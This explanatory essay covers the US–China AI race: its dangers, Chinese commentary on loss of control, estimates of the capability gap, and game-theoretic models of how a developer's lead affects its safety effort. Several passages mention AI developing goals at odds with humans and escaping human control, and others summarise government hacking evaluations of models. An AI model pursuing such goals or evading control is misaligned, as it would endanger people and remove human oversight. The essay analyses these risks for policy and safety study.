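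War could also start by miscalculation. Rendall and colleagues fear that a country losing ground might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with its "dead hand" system. A government might also fire early in a crisis if it feared, even wrongly, that AI could find its submarines or mobile missiles. If one side had secretly hacked the other's forces, both might enter a war expecting to win.

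### Secrecy between rivals

Rivals in a race have reason to hide their methods and failures. An alignment discovery in one country may then never reach the other, so the developer that gets to superintelligence first could lack knowledge its rival already has.

This argument questionably assumes that countries which hide their capabilities will also hide what they know about safety. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues recount that the United States, for a similar reason, told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. They expect that if one state finds a way to handle alignment and shares it, others will probably adopt it. They also see much less secrecy today than in the nuclear arms race, and most of the leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best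 models.

Some exchange of safety knowledge continues. In Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a participant reports that Chinese and American experts have kept up unofficial talks on loss of control, cyberattacks and biological threats, despite the tension between their governments. In April 2026, scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell met in London and signed a joint statement, which Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) summarises. They warned that within a year, groups with limited technical skill and no state backing might be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can carry out now.

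The London statement deals with attacks by third parties, which both governments already want to prevent. Cooperating to control each country's own best models would be harder, because a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful, and explaining the method could reveal how far ahead its developer is.

### Power concentrated in the winner

Catastrophe is possible even if the AI does exactly what its owner wants. The winner of the race could gain a decisive advantage, and courts, elections and armies would then be unable to restrain the few people who control the system. Aschenbrenner feared that an authoritarian government could use superintelligence to make its rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues find this fear reasonable but add that an American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States.

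A close race can push a country towards such a monopoly. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for a larger government role on security grounds, asserting that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. A single guarded project would be harder to steal from, but it would also put the technology in fewer hands, with less outside scrutiny.

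This path depends on a decisive, lasting advantage, which is less likely if the race stays close. If several countries or companies have similar systems, each can resist the others. A narrow lead therefore makes domination less likely while it stays narrow, even if it makes developers more likely to be careless.

### The case that a Chinese lead is the greater danger

People on the other side of this debate think a Chinese victory is the catastrophe to avoid. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. David Sacks's claim that every month counts reflects the same view, since a few delays could use up the U.S. lead.

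Supporters expect a Chinese lead to bring military, economic and political losses together. Aschenbrenner compared the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons, and warned that authoritarian states could use it for conquest abroad and total control at home. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes China as having the talent, political will and long-term investment to win, but as mainly lacking the best chips. If China gained a decisive advantage, American economic and military dominance would disappear, and some people think liberal democracy could too. Chinese companies have already used government support to undercut foreign makers of solar panels, batteries and drones, so the economic part of this fear has some precedent.

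There is also a safety argument for staying ahead. In his September 2026 essay calling on developers to pace the frontier, Amodei claims that Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. Even if China avoided those risks, he adds, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. If he is right, an American slowdown might leave a less careful developer facing the danger of losing control of AI.

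Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that the same systems will obey the state in China. The criticism is only partly fair, since Amodei mentions the alignment risks in Chinese projects before discussing the drones. Bauschard is more persuasive when he asks what the lead would consist of. China would have a serious advantage if it could carry out cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor recover from, but a higher position on a leaderboard might disappear with the next American release.

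The opposing case also supports some policies better than others. Fear of a Chinese lead is a good reason to protect model weights and restrict chip exports, which slow the follower. But it does little to justify skipping safety tests if Astral Codex Ten is right that safety work affects the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The opposing case becomes hard to answer only if the tests reveal a problem that would take months to fix.

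### Who gains from the story of a race

The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump, "America Must Win the AI War." Wang's company sold AI services to the American military. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* uses the advertisement to introduce a longer history of technology companies citing China when they wanted contracts or lighter regulation.

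"Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovations such as facial recognition. Scale AI and the defence company Palantir pressed for more military spending on AI and won contracts worth $249 million and up to $10 billion, respectively. Soon after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

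Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the researchers behind that history, concludes that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, compare the industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with private information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it believed it was in a decisive race.

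A financial motive doesn't make a claim false, and people in the industry can sincerely believe in both the race and its dangers. In the same year as his advertisement, Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns about officials who gamble on losing control. By November 2026 he was Meta's chief AI officer, and he warned that people might lose control of self-improving AI unless the whole industry changed course, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

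The aims of Chinese institutions are better evidence against the race story. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes these institutions' choice of other kinds of progress to the industry's constraints and Beijing's priorities. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di wants China to spread cheap, open models through developing countries, at a loss if necessary, as it once did with manufactured goods. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces China's attitude toward AI to science's role in rescuing the country from foreign aggression and internal collapse, and argues that talk of a race obscures this history.

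Yet some Chinese developers are trying to reach the frontier. South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* reported in June 2026 that they were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". Yu (2026), in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately Grasping the Frontier of AI and the Competitive Landscape"), notes that Xi Jinping has called faster AI development a strategic question for China. The government may care most about factories and exports while some Chinese companies pursue superintelligence, much as American companies did before the US government took an interest.

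Talk of a race can also start one. Rendall and colleagues worry that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start once it believes that the United States is. In a trust dilemma, believing that the other side is racing is enough to make a country race too.

### How Chinese officials and writers see the danger

In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Its effect on policy is unclear. Some Chinese readers understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, and the article does not call for slowing down.

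An earlier article on the journal's website, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?", 2026), also distinguished between taking the risk seriously and slowing development. Writing after the attack on Hugging Face, Zhong said that more and more people see loss of control as a real danger rather than science fiction. Zhong blames the United States for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety, but also criticises Europe's strict rules as bad for innovation. Zhong recommends faster governance and opposes refusing to develop AI.

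Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI scientist, goes further in an interview with People's Daily (2026), the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper. He warns against an AI arms race and says he would rather slow down a little than rush humanity into a danger it could not recover from. He says making superintelligence safe for everyone would require international cooperation, even if building the first one might not.

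China's security officials have more immediate worries. A September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, puts threats to social stability first, including deepfakes and influence operations, and cyber threats second, and does not mention human extinction (Thorbecke, 2026, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*). Beijing has also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering", and it sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke (2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). In late November, Global Times contrasted China's "fast, steady pace" with an American debate over whether to slow AI "arbitrarily" (*The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*).

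Thorbecke also reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese model makers might need to speed up. A follower can therefore face different pressure from a leader, who fears that stopping will let someone catch up. The follower may see the danger as the leader's problem and feel safe to hurry. If the leader is only six months ahead, though, the follower will face the same risks about six months later.

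On November 20, the day after the two presidents met, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting gives few details, according to jacquesthibs, so it is too early to tell whether either side will hold back.

### Whether a wide lead is safer

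Aschenbrenner wanted a wide American lead so that the United States could "cash in" part of it for safety work and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan depends on China not attacking while the lead grows. It also requires the United States either to intimidate Beijing into accepting the regime or to disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. The plan also assumes that Washington would want to use the lead for safety, but Rendall and colleagues see little concern about alignment in the Trump administration's pursuit of "global AI dominance".

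A large American lead could look to China like a "closing window", as Bauschard puts it. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable.

Keeping the race close does not remove the follower's motive to attack, because how threatening a lead looks also depends on how fast the leader is moving. A month's lead matters more as AI speeds up research, so the follower could have more to fear from a narrow lead during an intelligence explosion than from a wide one before it.

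A wide lead gives the leader time for a long investigation, but it also lets the leader aim for domination, and the follower cannot easily tell which the leader intends. If the leader openly spent six months of a nine-month lead on safety, it would get the safety work done and shrink the gap that frightens its rival. On this reasoning, a wide lead is safer if the leader starts using it for safety work early, before AI research speeds up sharply, because saving it for the end preserves more of the advantage that might provoke an attack.

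### The missile gap

All of this assumes that rivals know who is ahead. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviets had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and some American intelligence forecasts allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years. The air force, which wanted more missiles of its own, favoured high estimates. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of secret spy-plane photographs that he could not publish without revealing how he got them.

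Satellite pictures showed that the United States had been ahead all along. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for these missiles.

The build-up continued after the discovery. Kennedy had sped up missile programmes early in 1961, and his administration went on to plan for about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. An AI developer that learned its lead was longer than it thought might likewise continue at full speed. But Kennedy also ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, so the United States invested in safety while it was ahead and still racing.

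The Soviet response suggests that wide leads can be dangerous too. In October 1961, the Pentagon publicly announced that American nuclear forces were much stronger than Soviet ones. Correcting the earlier mistake showed Americans that they were safer than they had feared, but it also revealed to Soviet leaders that their rivals knew how weak they were. The following year, Nikita Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for Soviet weakness.

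Satellites can photograph data centres but not the models inside them, so a mistaken belief about who leads in AI could last longer than the Cold War belief in a missile gap did.

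## How far ahead the United States is, by measurement

Estimates published in 2026 of the gap between American and Chinese AI range from almost nothing to nine months. Some compare scores and others compare dates, and they use different models and tests. The gap should still be easier to measure than the missile gap was, because anyone can test an AI model once its developer has released it.

### Gaps in scores

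The smallest estimate of the American lead over China comes from the *2026 AI Index Report*, which Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published in April 2026. The report said the gap had "effectively closed", since the best American model led by just 2.7% in March. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers to the same question. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led China's Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points, whereas the best American model had led by more than 300 points in May 2023.

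Arena ratings work like chess ratings. A model that is D points ahead should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the votes, so a 300-point lead means winning about 85% of them and a 39-point lead about 56%. Chinese models have clearly become much better at answering the questions people ask on Arena. But the 2.7% is close to meaningless, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6% without a single vote changing.

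Other estimates of the gap between the United States and China also fell during 2026. Bloomberg's research arm found a gap of 6% in June on a set of tests called LiveBench, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

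A percentage gap also shrinks when a test becomes too easy. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes an experiment in which seven American and Chinese models each built a website for a fictional coffee shop. Most achieved 100% functional accuracy, so the test could not show which of them would do better at a harder task. The models did differ in price. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, cost $11.91.

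### Converting points into months

Epoch AI measures the gap between American and Chinese models in time, using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks on one scale and adjusts for their difficulty. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and counts back to the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook OpenAI's GPT-4.

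Anyone who knows how fast the best score is rising can convert a gap in points into months. If the gap is G points and the best score rises by r points a year, the follower is 12G/r months behind. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of seven points is

12 × 7/14 = 6 months.

Two models from late 2025 were almost exactly that far apart. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152, and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 145. At the current rate of progress, Kimi K2 Thinking was half a year behind, although its score was less than 5% lower.

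Converting the score gap into months is only as reliable as the estimates of the gap and of how fast the best score is rising. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from about 143 to 147, and that four-point range alone equals more than three months of progress. Epoch AI also estimates that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. At the older rate, seven points would have been nearly a year. The lag in months of a follower that stayed seven points behind throughout would therefore have fallen by almost half, only because the leader sped up.

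Even one organisation's figures in points and months can seem to conflict. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, and by eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months. The figures probably differ because scores rise in jumps. If the leader's best score jumps from 140 to 150 and the follower reaches 142 four months later, the follower trails by eight points but only four months, because the leader passed 142 when it jumped. A trend line drawn through the jumps would give a lag of about seven months.

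These estimates all measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A leader deciding whether to pause needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), estimated both when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. It found that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. It also projected that Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, until March 2027, 11 months after the announcement (with a range of about nine to 14 months). The trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies gave somewhat under nine months.

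The forecast suggests that if Anthropic had stopped at Mythos, China would have taken most of a year to catch up, instead of five months. The forecast assumes a straight trend line and uses an estimated score for Mythos, so it is much less certain than the backward-looking figure. But it is the better measure of how much time a leader could spend on safety.

### Why the choice of tests matters

A developer can make its model look closer to the frontier by choosing which tests to use. In spring 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published results suggesting that its V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the same model and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.

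CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. Here are six of them, with the scores of DeepSeek's model and of the best American model tested:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79% | 46% |
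| Translating programs between languages (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

On the mathematics test, both models score close to the maximum and the gap disappears. The gap is widest on the hacking challenges and on the two private tests, which DeepSeek could not easily have prepared its model for.

CAISI combined the results using a method borrowed from school examinations. The method assumes that a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))), and fits θ and δ to all the scores. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12 times as high. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

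CAISI is not neutral, since it describes part of its job as helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Outsiders also cannot check its private tests. But CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish, so CAISI's figure of eight months deserves more weight than DeepSeek's figure of two.

Independent indexes disagree as well. In July, Kimi K3 took third place on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 calculates that K3 was about a month and a half behind on that index, less than a third of its lag on the ECI. Office-style tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is very good at both. It did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it was behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.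 So K3 may have been nearly as useful as the best American models for everyday work, but further behind in general ability.

Artificial Analysis also changes its index from time to time. A forum exchange titled *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* cites a score of 53 for Claude Opus 4.6. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2* gives Claude Opus 5, a later model in the same series, a score of 51 on a newer version of the index, but the lower score reflects the change in the index rather than a decline in Opus. The November gap of 65 to 47 also comes from a revised index, and Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Comparing that gap with the one in July would therefore exaggerate how much China had fallen behind.

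### Open-weight models and hacking

Several of the best-known estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two gaps are similar in practice because, as Epoch AI points out, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. But the gaps can differ. In March 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one on Arena by 3.3%, according to Stanford HAI. The best Chinese model trailed by only 2.7%, so it cannot have been open-weight. If an American company released a very strong open-weight model, the gap between open and closed models would narrow without any progress in China.

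In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months.

Kimi K3 came out the same month. AISI and CAISI tested it together and concluded in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it was significantly below the most recent frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results. One test measured how far a model got towards exploiting each of 41 real weaknesses in the Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76% and K3 averaged 32%. The American models gained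 full control of the target in 20 cases, and K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts.

A model can therefore rank third in the world on a general index and still be far behind at a dangerous skill. The Decoder suggests that K3 learned largely from the answers of Anthropic's public models, which refuse advanced hacking requests. If so, the American lead may be longer in the capabilities that worry governments most than in everyday work.

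### Computing power

American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese companies, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose work ChinaTalk summarises, calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is roughly half that, and the usual explanation is that Chinese companies progress faster by building on the leaders' work.

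The calculation is based on how much capability has risen with computing power in the past, and other people interpret that record differently. It equates a 16-fold advantage in computing power with a 13-month lead, or about 11 months for each tenfold advantage. Under Astral Codex Ten's rule of one to two years for each tenfold advantage, the same 16-fold advantage would give a lead of 14 to 29 months.

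The American advantage in making chips is larger still. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. China makes up some of the difference by buying, smuggling or renting American chips, which should supply about two-thirds of its AI computing power by the end of 2027. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia carrying suitcases of hard drives that held their training data, to use about 300 servers they had rented there. Closing such channels would probably lengthen the American lead, since China would struggle to replace the American chips with its own. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion when running a model.

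A country's computing power shows how many experiments its researchers can run and how many copies of a model they can put to work, not how capable its models are today. But American companies can't devote all of their advantage to research, because they also have far more customers to serve.

### Whether the lead has been shrinking

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it said had cost very little to train, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Stanford HAI says R1 briefly matched the best American model that February. But on the ECI, R1 scored 139, slightly below the 143 scored by OpenAI's o1, which was about a month older.

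The lead then grew again. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American ones. By the end of the year, no Chinese model had overtaken o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

In the summer of 2026, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were released within about two months. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that China's leading models had closed the gap with the West. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, saw a real difference between these models and R1, which caused excitement but which they say nobody used for valuable work. K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), the simplest explanation for how such a small model could match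 the leading public American ones is that Zhipu is very good at its job.

By late November, commentators were saying that China was falling behind. Tom's Hardware attributed this to tighter American rules on renting chips in Asia, which had reportedly made Zhipu delay its releases, and to new defences against copying the output of American models. It cited a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and warned that the gap could now reach nine months. That figure is partly a forecast, and the Epoch estimate the article cites for the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 is six to seven months.

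| Date | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, ECI | 7 months on average |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI | Best Chinese and American models, Arena | 2.7% |
| January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 4 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American frontier, nine benchmarks | 8 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
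| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American frontier, Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American frontier, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

The lead shrank a great deal between 2023 and early 2025. Since then, broad estimates have mostly ranged from four to eight months, with no clear trend. Some of this variation comes from when the estimates were made. The measured gap drops when a strong Chinese model is released and grows until the next one, so an analysis written in the week of a release, as scaling01's was, measures the gap near its smallest. This timing probably contributed to both the summer's claim that China had caught up and the autumn's claim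 that it was falling behind.

A lead of six or seven months is at least three times the two-month lead in *AI 2027*, but leads of about two months exist between American companies. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points on Arena, xAI had 1,495 and Google had 1,494. With an eight-point lead, a company wins about 51% of the votes against its rival. In July, the two models at the top of the Artificial Analysis index came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had released them a month apart.

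### Models that nobody outside has seen

Release dates can understate a developer's lead by months. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and released Fable 5, which scaling01 believes is a smaller model derived from it, on 9 June. Dating this level of capability by the public release would therefore place it three and a half months after Anthropic's staff got access to it.

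In a forum exchange about the gap, one participant notes that Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored slightly higher on the Artificial Analysis index than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and infers from the release dates a gap of under two months. Another replies that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only a couple of weeks before releasing it, and puts the true gap at about six months.

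Adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models would raise its estimate of the American lead from six or seven months to eight or nine. The adjustment is reasonable given Mythos, but it is a guess, and the right correction changes with every model. Some of the lead in unreleased models may be time that American companies already spend on safety. scaling01 thinks their more thorough testing before release could account for about a month.

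Chinese companies may also have unreleased models. But a leading American company knows about its own, so it can see a longer lead over China's public models than outsiders can.

### If AI research speeds up

Even a correct figure in months could mislead once AI begins to speed up its own development. Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader's research suddenly becomes ten times faster. Two months later, the leader has made 20 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower has made two, so the gap has grown from six months' worth to 24. But if the lead is measured by how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, it is still six months, because the leader passed that level four months before the speedup.

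The follower now needs 24 months to reach the leader's current level if its research continues at the old pace. It needs six months if it gets the same tenfold boost at the level where the leader got it. With a sixteenth of the computing power, it would probably get a smaller boost and need more than six months, unless it stole the leader's model.

General indexes may not measure the skills that matter most at that stage. Kimi K3 ties with Fable 5 for first place on KernelBench, which tests how well a model writes the low-level code that makes AI chips run fast. Better low-level code makes experiments faster and cheaper, so China may trail by less in some of the skills that speed up AI research than it does on general indexes, though it has far fewer chips to use them on.

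## One-shot models: safety as a function of the lead

Several researchers have used game theory to work out how developers who care only about their own results would behave if their lead changed, which measurements of the lead don't show. The simplest models are one-shot games, in which every developer decides once how careful to be, and then one of them wins.

### Why a narrow lead makes the winner careless

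*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a model that much of the later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

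As in the calculation for OpenBrain, winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins with a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival's success. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the follower by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can beat it only by choosing a safety level below s − D. The follower would then have an AI that works with a probability of just under s − D. If it stays behind instead, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. So the follower undercuts the leader whenever

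s − D > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > D/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D is larger than e. A higher level would let the follower win, and a lower one would add danger without improving the leader's chance of winning.

| Lead (D) | Disaster risk with enmity 1 | Disaster risk with enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The leader wins all of these races, so any disaster is caused by its own AI. It cuts safety only because the follower could otherwise overtake it. Safety depends on the lead divided by enmity (D/e), so halving enmity increases safety as much as doubling the lead.

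The e in this calculation is the follower's enmity. If the two teams' enmities differ, the leader's own fear of losing has no effect on how careful it is. In this model, a leading American team hurries because of how much its rivals would mind coming second, whereas American officials often justify haste by saying how bad a Chinese victory would be.

### Converting the lead into months

A capability lead of 1 is just enough for a developer to achieve complete safety without falling behind a rival that takes no precautions. If complete safety took M months of work and each month removed an equal share of the risk, a lead of L months would correspond to D = L/M. This table uses an enmity of 1 and the same two leads as the earlier comparison with *AI 2027*.

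| Time needed for complete safety | Risk with a two-month lead | Risk with a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 33% | 0% |
| 9 months | 78% | 0% |
| 10 years | 98% | 93% |

The extra seven months of lead matter most when complete safety takes nine months of work, and much less when it takes ten years, because then neither leader would get through much of the work.

With an enmity of 1, the leader spends exactly the length of its lead on safety, as in the time budget for OpenBrain. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader two months ahead can spend up to four months on safety, because the follower would itself rather spend two months on safety than win with a more dangerous AI. So the leader's time for safety depends on the follower's caution as well as the lead.

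### The danger of knowing that a race is close

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated how the risk of disaster depends on what teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It is 1/3 if each knows only its own, and 5/12 if both capabilities are public.

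When a team knows nothing, it has little to gain from cutting safety. Lowering safety from 1 to 0.99 raises the team's chance of winning by half a percentage point. But the team would win half the time without the cut, and in those cases the cut adds a 1% risk of disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams take every precaution.

A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses a safety level of c/2. If its rival does the same, the rival's score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a team with safety s wins with probability c − s. Its average payoff is s(c − s), which is highest at s = c/2. Weaker teams therefore take more risks. The stronger team always wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3.

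When capabilities are public, safety depends only on the size of the lead. In a quarter of races, the lead is at least 1 and the winner takes every precaution. In the rest, the average risk is about 56%.

Knowing a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. If two teams both have a capability of 1.8 and neither knows the other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.9, and the risk is 10%. If they learn that they are equally capable, each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so they undercut each other until neither takes any precautions. By contrast, a team with a capability of 1.2 takes a 40% risk if it doesn't know its rival's capability, but no risk if it learns that the rival's is only 0.1.

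On average, the harm is greater in this example because close races are common. When teams don't know each other's capabilities, the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak, but when capabilities are public, two strong teams are just as dangerous as two weak ones if they are close. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, the risk is 8% when they are private and 23% when they are public. Public information can be safer, though, when enmity is low and teams differ little in capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 1, making capabilities public lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

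In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case in which nobody knows anything, because no one knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know much more. They can test their rivals' released models but not the unreleased ones, so they are somewhere between the private-information and public-information cases.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that an AI built without precautions always causes a disaster, so the percentages are not forecasts. If it did so only one time in five, a lead of 0.1 would give a risk of 18%. A less dangerous technology can make developers less careful. In this case, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 would make no difference, because the follower would accept such a small danger to win.

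The model also assumes that every precaution slows development, although some safety work saves at least as much time as it takes. If the first 30% of safety caused no delay, a leader with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1 would choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.1, and the risk would fall from 90% to 60%. A given increase in the lead would still raise safety by the same amount as before.

Being first may not always be an advantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make companies release AI too early but can also make them wait too long, because each hopes to learn from the others' experiments. Early release is more likely when the companies' technologies are similar.

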